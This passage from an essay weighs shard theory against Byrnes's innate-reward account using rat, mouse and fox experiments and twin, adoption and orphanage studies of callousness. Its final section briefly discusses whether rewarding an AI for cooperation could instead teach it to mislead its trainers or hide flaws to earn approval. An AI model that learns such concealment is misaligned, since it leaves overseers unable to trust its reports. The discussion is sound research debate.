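| Length of the reward function | Relatively simple | Thousands of lines, later dozens to hundreds | Thousands of lines sounds reasonable |
| What it responds to | Mainly sensations, though Pope apparently accepts learned predictors | Sensations and thoughts, including what others seem to feel | Options and new information, plus innate circuits matched to learned ideas |
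| Effect of changing it | Different values, but often tolerable ones | Large for some parts, such as Approval Reward | Probably small for status, larger for kindness |

### What observations could settle

Observation can't settle whether a reward function of a given length counts as crude, but researchers could investigate how long the brain's reward function is. They could map the hypothalamus and brainstem and count the separate circuits that react to other people. Finding two or three would favour a short reward function, while finding hundreds would favour a long one.

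To find out whether thoughts can trigger innate reward, researchers would have to see whether the brain's reward system keeps responding when someone reads about a friend's bad luck many times and the news never leads to a smile, a touch or anything else innately rewarding or unpleasant. Recording a response isn't enough, because the learned value function also reacts to news and both accounts therefore predict one. If the response faded as fast as the response to any other cue that had stopped predicting reward, that would count against Byrnes. If it persisted, shard theorists would need to find a hidden reward maintaining it.

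The effect of changing the reward function is harder to study, since nobody can edit a newborn's innate rewards. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who live in the same society as everyone else but don't come to care about others in the usual way. This suggests that some innate difference matters a great deal, but that difference could be in attention or in how the person learns from punishment, and not in the reward function. A stronger case would need people with similar upbringings who differ in one known innate reaction, such as the response to eye contact.

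Cannell and Byrnes make different predictions about how small children behave toward people who can't affect them. If children seek approval only because other people control what happens to them, they should stop trying to please someone once they learn that this person's opinion doesn't affect what happens to them. If approval is innately rewarding, they should keep trying.

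## Animal experiments on innate motivation and social behaviour

Researchers can change a rat's bodily needs overnight and switch particular cells in a mouse's brain on and off. Such experiments bear on Byrnes's claims that innate circuits respond to learned predictions and that evolution built specific social instincts into the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats to avoid a metal lever. Each time, the lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and nothing followed the third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

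These rats had never been short of salt. One night the researchers injected them with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency, and the next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than eleven times as much as on any earlier day, though that ratio is large partly because they had been avoiding it. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them chew on any metal lever.

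Later that day the rats tasted the strong salt solution again. They licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, both signs of pleasure in rats, 40 times as often as on any earlier day. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since.

Judging by its statistics, the study used only about a dozen rats. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that the sugar lever may have taught the rats that levers can be attractive. But earlier experiments found much the same thing without levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had once tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour. When they were short of sodium, they sought out and drank the bitter or sour liquid, even though it no longer contained salt and they had never tasted salt in that state.

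### Why past reward does not predict the change

The temporal-difference rule shows what a learner would do if it relied only on past reward. If the salty taste gives a reward of −1 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the estimated value of seeing the lever is about −0.99 after 50 pairings. On the test day nothing follows the lever, so the reward is 0, and the estimate can rise slowly towards 0 but never above it. This learner would avoid the lever at first and eventually become indifferent to it.

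Now suppose instead that the rat learns to predict salt, and that an innate circuit decides whether salt is good:

pull of the lever = k × p

Here p is the learned prediction of salt, from 0 to 1, and k is an innate factor that equals −1 when the body has enough sodium and +1 when it doesn't. The injection changes k overnight without changing p.

The table below applies both rules to the experiment. On the day of the deficiency, the rats saw the salt lever ten times without salt and then ten times with it. The calculation assumes that salt gave a reward of +1 that day. The rewards and learning rate are invented.

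| | Past reward only | Innate factor × prediction | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sodium, after training | −0.99 | −0.99 | Avoided the lever |
| First sight of the lever when deficient | −0.99 | +0.99 | Approached and nibbled it |
| Sodium back to normal | +0.53 | −0.77 | Partly returned to avoiding it |

The last row is a second problem for a learner that relies only on past reward. Its most recent experiences of the lever were pleasant, so it should still have liked the lever when its sodium returned to normal.

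A world model alone can't explain why the rats approached the lever. They could predict that salt was coming, but they couldn't have learned from experience that they would now enjoy it. Shard theory allows rewards to depend on the state of the body, as when the baby's sugar circuit releases a reward only if she is hungry. But that circuit responds to a taste, and the rats approached the lever before tasting anything, so some innate circuit must have responded to the prediction.

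Byrnes makes this argument in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He proposes that the rats' learned predictors send the same signal in both states, something like "salt is about to arrive", and that the Steering Subsystem responds to it differently when the body needs sodium. Robinson and Berridge reach a similar conclusion in other terms. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the general idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that learned cues combine with the body's current state to produce motivation.

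Recordings of dopamine neurons fit this picture. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, tasting salt pushed the neurons' activity below its resting level in normal rats, but produced larger peaks than sugar did in sodium-deficient rats. However, the researchers know of no other food that can switch between punishing and rewarding an animal in this way. Salt deficiency can be fatal, so animals may have evolved unusually good mechanisms for dealing with it. A circuit for salt is therefore only modest evidence that similar circuits exist for friendship.

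The result also doesn't count against reinforcement learning in general. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a built-in drive to an ordinary reinforcement-learning program. The drive measures how far the body is from a healthy balance and lets the program model how need and taste combine.

### Where rats do have to learn

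Another experiment seems to contradict the salt result. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats used both about equally, even though thirst should have made them prefer the lever. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more.

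Byrnes thinks the difference is mostly due to timing. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as soon as the lever retracted. In the thirst experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a feeder and open a flap before it could drink. He proposes that predictions of bodily reactions fade quickly over delays and extra steps, while the general sense that a plan is worthwhile lasts much longer. For example, someone might spell-check a job application because their crush wants to date a person with a job, and the work would seem worthwhile without making their heart race.

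One of Balleine's early results supports this view. Rats that had learned to press a food lever when hungry kept pressing it when full, but seldom opened the flap to the food. Their lack of hunger affected them at the flap, where food was only a moment away, without any new learning. The smell of the food might also explain this, but Byrnes reports that a later, more systematic experiment found that learning mattered more when the outcome was more distant.

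This limit matters for Byrnes's claim that merely believing a distant friend is suffering can stay unpleasant. If innate circuits respond mainly to what seems about to happen, the belief alone might have very little effect until the person vividly pictures the friend. That would give him an alternative to Pope and Turner's explanation of why people help a nearby child more than a distant one.

### Caring for pups

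In *I wonder how the following behavioral patterns fit into Shard Theory*, a reader of Pope and Turner's September 2022 essay raised the salt result and a second puzzle. The post describes female mammals that avoid or even kill the young of their own species until pregnancy changes their brains, after which they immediately care for their newborns. The reader suggested that pregnancy might make simple actions with pups rewarding, and that more complex care could develop from those actions. One respondent conceded that "hardcoded" hypotheses predict both results more strongly, and that a version of shard theory with only reinforcement and predictive learning "loses points" on them, but added that they might have missed an implication of the theory.

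The concession about salt seems right, but the one about mothers goes further than the evidence from mice warrants. *A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area* describes virgin female mice as spontaneously maternal, and *Involvement of MCH-oxytocin neural relay within the hypothalamus in murine nursing behavior* adds that they readily care for pups when exposed to them. Behaviour changes more clearly in males. According to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*, virgin males often attack pups, but after mating and living with a female they carry stray pups back to the nest.

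Much of the research on how the brain controls parental behaviour concerns the medial preoptic area, a small region at the front of the hypothalamus. *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* reports that damage there reduced most maternal behaviour and that electrical stimulation increased it. Both methods affect every cell in the area, which also helps control body temperature, thirst, sleep and sex.

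In 2014, Wu and colleagues narrowed the search to cells that make galanin, a chemical messenger, as Miyamichi (2024) describes in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*. Many of these cells were active after mice had cared for pups. Destroying them severely impaired parental behaviour in both sexes, and activating them with light in virgin males suppressed attacks on pups. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers manipulated the cells and the behaviour changed.

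Later experiments suggest that the circuit also makes retrieving pups rewarding. Activating preoptic cells that carry oestrogen receptors made mice retrieve pups. These cells appear to release dopamine neurons from inhibition, and the dopamine neurons become active each time a female retrieves a pup. Silencing the dopamine neurons delays retrieval, by an amount that depends on how active they were in earlier trials. This looks like learning from reward. If so, the reward for handling pups would be part of what is innate, and practice would improve the skill.

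Hormones can prepare the circuit in advance. Female mice get better at retrieving pups during pregnancy, before they have any of their own to learn from. Ammari and colleagues showed in 2023 that this improvement depends on oestrogen and progesterone receptors in the medial preoptic area. Removing either receptor from the galanin cells alone disrupted the improvement. In late pregnancy, these cells are less active at rest but respond more readily.

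A similar route may exist in males. In *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation*, the hormone prolactin excited 11 of 13 galanin cells from virgin male mice. These recordings show that prolactin can act on the circuit, but not that it makes a particular male a good father.

Other cells promote attacks on pups. In one pair of regions studied in females, cells for care and cells for attack inhibit each other, and in mothers the balance shifts towards care. So the same pup can trigger care or attack depending on the state of an innate circuit. Byrnes's proposed friend-or-enemy setting is loosely similar, but these experiments don't show that the mouse circuit responds to what the pup feels.

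Learning still plays a part, since virgin females can learn to retrieve pups by watching an experienced mother. Pairing pup calls with oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and nursing, lastingly strengthens the cortex's response to those calls. An innate signal seems to train the cortex to respond to important sounds, as both accounts would predict.

This evidence rules out a theory in which animals learn to care for young entirely from food, warmth and similar rewards. It also supports Byrnes's view that evolution builds complex machinery for social behaviour below the cortex. But Pope and Turner already allow an innate smile detector, and they could add a pup detector without changing the rest of their theory.

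The salt experiment's design could provide a better test. Researchers could teach virgin male mice that a lever predicts a pup, let the males mate and live with a female, and then show them the lever alone before they meet another pup. If the males approached the lever the first time they saw it again, their new state would have changed their response to a learned prediction. If they approached it only after meeting another pup, the reward would seem to depend on the pup itself, which is closer to what Pope and Turner describe.

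### Company, bonds and tameness

Mice also seem to have an innate need for company. Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, published by Liu and colleagues in 2025, on circuits in the hypothalamus that respond to isolation and reunion. Isolation produces an unpleasant state, and mice that have been alone interact more when they meet others again. David Anderson's group at Caltech found a separate hypothalamic circuit that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating.

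So loneliness seems to work somewhat like hunger, and it is a social instinct in Byrnes's sense. But a lonely mouse could want company without caring how its companion feels. A shard theorist could treat the relief of reunion as another simple reward that might lead to attachment to particular companions.

Social instincts can't safely be attributed to a single chemical. Oxytocin was long the standard explanation for why prairie voles form lasting pairs, but in 2023 researchers found that prairie voles without oxytocin receptors still bond. Miyamichi notes that mouse mothers without oxytocin signalling care for pups almost normally, except when food is scarce or stress is high, whereas fathers depend on it much more. These findings don't show that voles learn to bond from ordinary rewards, because other innate mechanisms could produce the bond.

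Another approach is to give genetically different animals the same upbringing. In an experiment begun in Siberia in 1959, geneticists bred the silver foxes that reacted most calmly to people, and limited the pups' contact with people so that training couldn't explain the results. Within a few generations, some pups wagged their tails and whined for human attention.

Genes clearly made a difference, but perhaps only by reducing fear. A less fearful fox stays near people long enough to learn that they bring food and pleasant contact. If reduced fear was the only genetic effect, the tame foxes would have grown fond of people roughly as shard theory describes. The same doubt applies to comparisons between hand-raised wolves and dogs. The fox experiment would support Byrnes if the tame foxes found human company more rewarding than other foxes with the same level of fear did.

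### Counting cell types

Marblestone sees support for Byrnes in maps that sort brain cells into types by which genes are active in them. In Asterisk he cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He argues that a learning system needs only a fairly generic structure, whereas a system that sets goals needs many specialised parts, so he would expect the variety to have evolved in the regions that set goals.

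The count fits his view, but it is weak evidence about reward. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, temperature and sleep, and would need many kinds of cell for those jobs even if the only reward they sent the cortex was for sugar. The cell types also don't each correspond to one instinct. Miyamichi reports about a dozen types among the galanin cells alone, and about a dozen among the cells with oestrogen receptors, which overlap with the galanin cells. The cells most clearly linked to parenting are a smaller group identified by a different gene.

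Marblestone's evidence from fruit flies is better because it shows where the signals go. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of internal state and external cues. Each kind signals to a different part of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. So even a very small brain appears to use many training signals. The equivalent evidence in mammals would be a map of which hypothalamic cells affect learning in the cortex and striatum, and when those cells are active.

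### From mice to people

These results may not fully apply to people, partly because mice detect pheromones with a special organ in the nose. Disabling that organ makes virgin males less likely to attack pups. Miyamichi also points out that parental behaviour depends on many brain regions beyond these circuits and that the frontal cortex is far larger in people. Researchers know little about how the frontal cortex interacts with the older circuits during care.

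A second difficulty is that caring for infants isn't the same as responding to feelings. Rats that free trapped companions come closer to compassion, but Byrnes notes that a liking for happy squeaks could also explain this. A more informative experiment would prevent the rat from hearing, smelling or touching its companion, and let it learn from an arbitrary light whether the companion was trapped. If the rat turned off the light without ever having been rewarded for it, a liking for squeaks would be hard to accept as the explanation.

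The experiments on mice suggest a simpler explanation of the woman at the station. Virgin female mice retrieve other mice's pups. If people have a similar instinct, the boy's crying and small size could make her care about him even if she had no circuit for detecting his feelings and no past experience with smiling children. But that instinct wouldn't make her care about a grown colleague who mentions, in a steady voice, that his father has died.

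## Twin, adoption and deprivation studies of human values

Miller argued in 2022 that shard theory is wrong about where human values come from, relying mostly on studies of twins and adopted children. Identical twins share more of their genes than fraternal twins do, and some adopted children grow up with parents who aren't related to them. Researchers can use these differences to study the influence of genes, since they can't breed people for calmness, as the Siberian geneticists bred foxes, or edit a newborn's innate rewards.

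### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences between people:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. To estimate the genetic part, researchers compare identical twins, who have almost all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The usual model divides the variance into three shares. A is the share due to genes, C is the share due to the environment that siblings have in common, and E is everything else, including errors of measurement. If the model is right, identical twins should correlate by A + C and fraternal twins by ½A + C. Subtracting one from the other gives

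A = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

For example, *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) used mothers' ratings of callous-unemotional traits (low empathy, lack of guilt and shallow emotion) in British twins. At age seven, the correlation was 0.65 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins. So A is 2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.60, C is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05, and E is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

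Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so a figure of 60% for callousness doesn't mean that genes hard-code 60% of a child's callousness. A trait can depend heavily on genes and still have low heritability. In *Heritability*, Byrnes gives the example of how many arms people have. Genes build the arms, but most of the variation comes from accidents. A trait can also be heritable without being hard-coded, as divorce is, since no gene encodes what marriage is.

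Heritability also changes with the population. Suppose the genetic variance of a trait is 6 and the environmental variance is 4, so its heritability is 60%. If upbringings became much more unequal and the environmental variance rose to 14, the heritability would fall to 30% without any change in anyone's genes. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer complains in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that people often repeat this point and then quickly forget it.

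Heritability also doesn't show how genes have their effect. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starves and bullies red-haired children, who then do badly on intelligence tests. Researchers running a twin study there would correctly find that genes made a difference to scores, but the genes for red hair would lower scores only because of how the society treats children who have them.

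### Miller's critique and the replies

Miller's main point is that values are heritable. He cites a 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average heritability of 0.49. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and says religiosity, sexual jealousy, sensitivity to injustice and attitudes to dishonesty are heritable too. Growing up in the same family often explains much less of the variation than genes do.

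Miller's second argument is that heritability usually rises as children grow up. As he reads shard theory, it should fall, because genes set up a few reward circuits before birth and upbringing does the rest. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of kind and helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. Some heritable differences, such as how people vote or treat their own children, can't appear until later in life.

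Pope was surprised to be read as a blank-slate theorist, and conceded that he and Turner should have been clearer. He guessed that genes explain roughly half the variance in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is mostly about how genes can influence values when they can't refer directly to learned concepts, so it doesn't predict any particular heritability, though he thought it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner added that the theory allows reward circuits to differ between the sexes or change over a lifetime.

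Turner had already given mathematical ability as an example of a heritable trait that probably isn't hard-coded. Human ancestors had little use for it, so evolution probably didn't build a circuit for algebra. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, including the ones people end up using for mathematics.

Genes can also influence values by changing what happens to a person. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* imagined someone who is small and weak for genetic reasons. Aggressive people are more dangerous to them, so they learn to be more fearful, and their fearfulness would appear heritable in a twin study. A reader of Miller's critique argued more generally that if genes affect people's experiences, and experiences shape values as shard theory says, then shard theory implies that values are heritable.

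These replies answer Miller's first point. Pope and Turner don't hold the theory that twin studies rule out, in which everyone has identical innate rewards, learns in the same way and differs only because of luck and upbringing. But the replies also mean that heritability can't support shard theory, because the theory would have been compatible with almost any estimate.

Byrnes thinks a learning brain should produce heritability that rises with age. He imagines a girl called Alice whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing to her, though he doesn't know what kind of reward could do that. If she grows up without ever hearing the arguments for it, she won't be an authoritarian child. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she has probably come across the arguments and liked them. Similarly, identical twins who leave home can each look for the friends, jobs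 and beliefs that suit them. Because their innate rewards are alike, they may drift towards similar lives, even if their parents' rules once pushed them in other directions.

Not every trait follows the pattern Miller describes. Applying the twin formula to the correlations that Takahashi and colleagues report at four ages gives these rough shares for callousness:

| Age | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes (A) | Shared environment (C) | Everything else (E) |
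|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The genetic share doesn't rise between seven and sixteen. This is a weak test of Byrnes's explanation, though, because most sixteen-year-olds still live with their parents, and their options have only begun to widen in the way he describes.

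The same study does support Miller's view that genes matter after early childhood. Takahashi and colleagues separated each child's starting level of callousness from how it changed over the nine years. Genes explained 76.5% of the differences in starting level and 43.6% of the differences in change. (The first figure is higher than the 60% above because it leaves out ups and downs particular to one age.) The genetic influences on change were also mostly different from those on the starting level. Byrnes can accommodate this because he believes that innate rewards change as the body develops, most obviously with sex drive at puberty.

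### Whether early learning lasts

Byrnes thinks people mostly learn continuously throughout their lives. On this view, children settle into whatever their innate rewards favour around their parents, then into whatever those rewards favour among friends, and later into whatever works for them as adults. He contrasts this with a picture in which children learn certain habits of thought and behaviour and then get stuck with them for life.

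A simplified version of the learning rule from earlier shows the difference. Let v be how appealing a boy finds tidying his room, let r be the reward he gets for it, and after each time let

v ← v + α(r − v)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that years of praise for tidying have raised v to 1, and then he moves out and nobody praises him, so r is 0. If the learning rate α is still 0.1, v falls to about 0.04 after he has tidied thirty times, so the effects of upbringing should fade once circumstances change. If α dropped to 0.001 when he grew up, v is still 0.97 after the same thirty times, so the effects should last.

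The evidence from families mostly favours the first. Byrnes says that parenting can affect how children behave, but that these effects fade when they grow up. Adoptive siblings, who share a home but not genes, are hardly more alike in adult personality than strangers. He also points to rapid cultural change. Most Americans once opposed gay marriage, and many of the same people later changed their minds, which would be odd if childhood fixed such attitudes.

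There are exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias, which can last a lifetime. Upbringing also strongly affects which political party people identify with and which religion they belong to, but not how liberal or conservative they are. Byrnes suggests that families and local culture set a default in these cases. A big political party includes people of many temperaments, so someone can keep identifying with it while their opinions gradually shift to suit their own temperament.

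People can also stay the same because they never have the experience that would change them. Someone who is afraid of dogs avoids them, so never finds out that most are harmless. A person who would love needlework may never try it unless a parent does it at home. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that the range of possible lives is so large that a lifetime may be too short to get from one part to another.

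Shard theory seems to depend more than Byrnes's account on early values lasting into adulthood. Pope and Turner say that people who foresee that an experience would change their values tend to avoid it, as most people avoid heroin. If people were very good at protecting their early values, and parents strongly influenced those values, adoptive siblings should have similar values as adults.

But parents may never have had that much influence. Byrnes stresses that they control few of a child's rewards. If a girl enjoys defiant thoughts, she might be rewarded for them 3,000 times a day, always at the right moment. Her parents praise her only a few times a day, they can't see what she is thinking, and their praise may embarrass her. This helps explain why parents have so little lasting influence, but it also weakens the case against the second picture, because siblings who learned different things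 at home would grow up different even if nothing they learned ever faded. The stronger evidence for continuous learning is that parental effects appear in childhood and later disappear.

All this applies to ordinary upbringings. Adoption agencies don't place children at random with violent or starving families, so adoption studies provide little evidence about such extreme conditions. Byrnes thinks it's pretty likely that severe abuse or neglect can change what someone is like as an adult.

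### Callousness in twins

Callous-unemotional traits matter here because they are close to an absence of genuine care. They resemble some features of adult psychopathy, and antisocial behaviour in children who have them tends to be severe and lasting. When a reader asked Byrnes whether sociopaths have a weak Approval Reward, he said basically yes, and a weak Sympathy Reward too. He thinks a sociopath may still want to dominate people, because he attributes that desire to a separate drive.

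Viding and colleagues carried out an early twin study of callous children, *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005). Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of twins, and the researchers picked out 612 children whose callousness was at least 1.3 standard deviations above average. According to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, heritability in this group was 67%. Antisocial behaviour was much more heritable among callous children than among children who behaved badly but weren't callous.

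*The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat lower heritability across the whole range of callousness: 0.51 in 598 American pairs from poorer neighbourhoods and 0.59 in 6,743 British pairs. The British twins belong to the Twins Early Development Study, which also supplied the children for Viding's work and for the table above, so these results aren't independent.

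For the American correlations, 0.46 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal, the simple formula gives a shared environment of −0.06, but a share of variance can't be negative. Chance could explain this in a sample of that size. Byrnes points out that it also happens when genes work in combination, because fraternal twins share only about a quarter of pairs of genes. He thinks such combinations are important for personality, in which case the usual figures for A mix two kinds of genetic effect.

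The 2026 study's main finding was that callousness may have more than one origin. In both samples, influences the twins didn't share mattered more among anxious children. Tomlinson and colleagues take this to support a theory that some children are callous mainly for genetic reasons, while others become callous and anxious in response to adversity such as abuse. In the larger sample, genes also seemed to matter less among anxious children, though this reversed in one version of the model. The researchers had no measure of trauma, so they couldn't check whether adversity was responsible. They also relied on mothers to rate both anxiety and callousness.

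The high heritability of callousness favours Byrnes if the inherited difference is in something like his compassion and spite circuit, but callousness would also be heritable if Pope and Turner are right that care grows out of a crude smile detector. Some babies would be born with a stronger smile detector than others, would find more reward in other people's company, and would grow up to care about them more. The twin figures could be identical under both accounts because they measure how much innate differences matter, not what the innate machinery responds to.

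To get further, researchers have to find out what the children inherit. Dadds and colleagues found that young children whose fathers had a psychopathic kind of fearlessness tended to make little eye contact during an interaction task. Byrnes thinks his circuit fires most strongly during eye contact, so a child who avoids it would get fewer of the circuit's rewards. But the child would also see fewer smiles, so the finding doesn't distinguish between the accounts either.

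### Callousness in adopted children

Adoption makes it easier to separate the effects of genes from those of parenting. Takahashi and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hyde and colleagues of 561 American children. Half had joined their adoptive families within two days of birth. The biological mothers reported their history of antisocial behaviour, including serious crimes. When the children were 18 months old, researchers filmed 334 of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute tidying task and counted remarks like "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated the children's callousness.

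| Predictor | Change in callousness, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Biological mother's severe antisocial behaviour | +0.16 |
| Adoptive mother's praise | −0.19 |
| Biological mother's behaviour, when the adoptive mother praised little | +0.24 |
| Biological mother's behaviour, when the adoptive mother praised a lot | +0.01 |

Each figure is the change in callousness for a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor. Children seem to have inherited some risk from mothers who didn't raise them, and praise seems to have removed nearly all of it. The effects are small. Squaring the first two figures suggests that each predictor explains at most about 3% or 4% of the variation in callousness.

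One worry is that warm children are easier to praise. In *Heritability*, Byrnes mocks a study that blamed harsh adoptive parents for their children's callousness, when the parents were more likely reacting to it. Hyde's team partly addressed this by adjusting for how callous the children already were at 18 months, and the effect of praise stayed the same size. A harder problem is that the adoptive mothers supplied the ratings, and a mother who praises her toddler a lot may also describe the toddler more kindly.

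The study also can't be used to distinguish between Byrnes's two accounts of learning, because the children were two years old and still living with the mothers who praised them. Byrnes would expect an effect at that age and would want to know how much of it remained at age thirty.

These results don't quite fit Byrnes's view of sociopaths, however. If the inherited risk consisted of a weak Approval Reward, the children at highest risk should have responded least to praise, but praise made the most difference to them. Perhaps they inherited something else, or perhaps mothers who praise a lot also differ in other ways, such as how much they cuddle their children.

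A second study of the same families, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), traced two inherited routes to callousness. Fearless biological mothers had fearless children, who then tended to become callous, and positive parenting weakened this link. Biological mothers who showed little warmth towards others also had more callous children. The first route doesn't require an inherited difference in social reward, because a fearless child might learn less from being told off, just as the tame foxes might have differed from wild ones only in fear. The second route fits Byrnes better, but the researchers couldn't trace it through the children's own early friendliness, where a difference in social reward should have shown up.

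Comparing identical twins is another way to test whether parenting affects callousness, because genes can't explain why one twin is more callous than the other. Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018) used this design in *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression* and concluded that parenting matters. An earlier study of the same kind had found little sign that harsh parenting makes children callous.

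*Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* summarizes a much larger study of older adoptees, in which Kendler and colleagues followed 18,070 people and counted criminal convictions. The odds of a conviction were about 1.5 times as high for adoptees with criminal behaviour among biological relatives they had never lived with, and 1.3 to 1.4 times as high for those with criminal behaviour in the adoptive family. The home was therefore associated with convictions nearly as strongly as genes were. Unlike Hyde's team, these researchers found no sign that a good home specifically reduced the inherited risk. But a conviction is a poor measure of callousness, since people also break the law out of poverty, addiction or loyalty to friends.

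### Severe early deprivation

Romanian orphanages under Nicolae Ceaușescu, and for some years after his fall in 1989, provided evidence of what happens to children who get very little care, which studies of twins and ordinary adoptees do not show. Staff fed and changed large groups of infants on a schedule, and few of the children had an adult who regularly comforted or played with them.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is especially informative because it was a randomized experiment. Researchers assigned half of 136 institutionalized children, aged 6 to 31 months, to foster families. At three and a half, about 49% of the fostered children were securely attached to their caregiver, meaning they used that person for comfort and as a safe base for exploring. The figure was about 18% in the group that stayed in institutional care and 65% among local children who had always lived with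 their families. Children who moved to foster families before the age of two generally did better than those who moved later.

The project also measured callousness at about age twelve. Children who had spent their early lives in institutions were more callous on average than those who hadn't. Boys randomly assigned to foster care were less callous on average than boys left in institutions, but girls showed no such difference. Because the assignment was random, neither genes nor the children's earlier behaviour can easily explain the boys' result. It is therefore better evidence than Hyde's that experience affects callousness, and the effect lasted years after placement.

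The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania before the age of three and a half. It wasn't randomized, but it followed the children into adulthood. Children who had spent less than six months in an institution turned out much like children adopted within Britain. Many of those who had spent longer still had social difficulties as young adults, despite many years in good homes. But about a fifth of this group had no significant problems at any age the researchers checked.

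These lasting effects fit the view that early learning becomes fixed, at least after extreme neglect. They could also reflect damage to the brain systems used for learning, since the children lacked stimulation, and often food, while their brains were growing quickly. Recovery after placement shows that much of what they had missed could still develop.

Both accounts predict that deprived children should have trouble caring about others. According to shard theory, these children missed the smiles and comfort that would have rewarded them for attending to people. In Byrnes's account, their compassion and spite circuit may have been intact, but they had few friendly adults to practise on and little reason to categorise anyone as a friend. Children in the orphanages lacked both the rewards and the opportunities to learn, so comparing them with other children can't show which lack caused the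 harm.

A more suggestive symptom, common among these children, was unusual friendliness to strangers. Some would walk off with an adult they had just met. In the Bucharest project, foster care reduced this behaviour less than it reduced emotional withdrawal. Evidently a child can be strongly drawn to people in general without having had a devoted caregiver. We would expect this if an innate drive makes company attractive, as one seems to in isolated mice. But learning could also explain the behaviour, since somebody still fed these children every day, and a baby who learns that any adult might bring food has a reason to approach them all.

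## Whether rewarding cooperation can produce genuine care for others

If severe neglect can make children more callous, perhaps generous rewards for kindness can make them care about others. Commenters on Pope and Turner's September 2022 essay discussed a version of this idea for AI. One reader argued that people become cooperative because they live among others of similar power who react to what they do. A defender of the theory, apparently Pope, answered that the people who train an AI decide what earns a reward, so they "can simply choose to reinforce cooperative behavior".

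Another participant thought the reward should also depend on the learner's reasons. The first reader worried that people give rewards according to what they believe, so a learner can earn them by misleading people. For example, the reader said, a software developer mentions a possible security flaw, the users panic, and the developer learns to keep quiet next time. Someone, apparently Turner, replied that the developer's situation does encourage concealment but that the general conclusion was far too broad. If someone thanks a learner for a rescue that never happened, the thanks strengthen whatever the learner was thinking, which need not have been a plan to deceive. The learner might have been thinking that this person would approve, and the respondent conceded that strengthening that thought would be bad in a different way.

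Byrnes's counterexample was again high-functioning sociopaths. When someone claimed elsewhere that hurting people usually fails because social norms punish it, he brought up two such people he has known.

### Two motives for the same act

A four-year-old, Maya, might help her little brother rebuild his tower of blocks when it collapses and he cries, and get a hug from their father. If she helped because she noticed that her brother was upset, the hug strengthens noticing and acting on his distress. She should then notice it sooner next time, and perhaps in other children too. But if she helped because she noticed their father in the doorway, the same hug strengthens checking for an audience, even though the father sees the same act. The example in the summary from CHAI, of a joke that makes a friend smile, has the same ambiguity, because people tell jokes both to cheer others up and to seem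 funny.

A small model shows what follows from this. The numbers are invented. Let C be the strength of Maya's concern for her brother and S the strength of her wish to look helpful. On each occasion, concern takes charge with probability

C / (C + S)

and otherwise the wish to look helpful does. Concern leads her to help every time, while the wish to look helpful does so only if someone is watching, which is half the time. Anyone watching praises her, and praise adds 1 to whichever motive was in charge. The result depends on what happens after she helps unseen.

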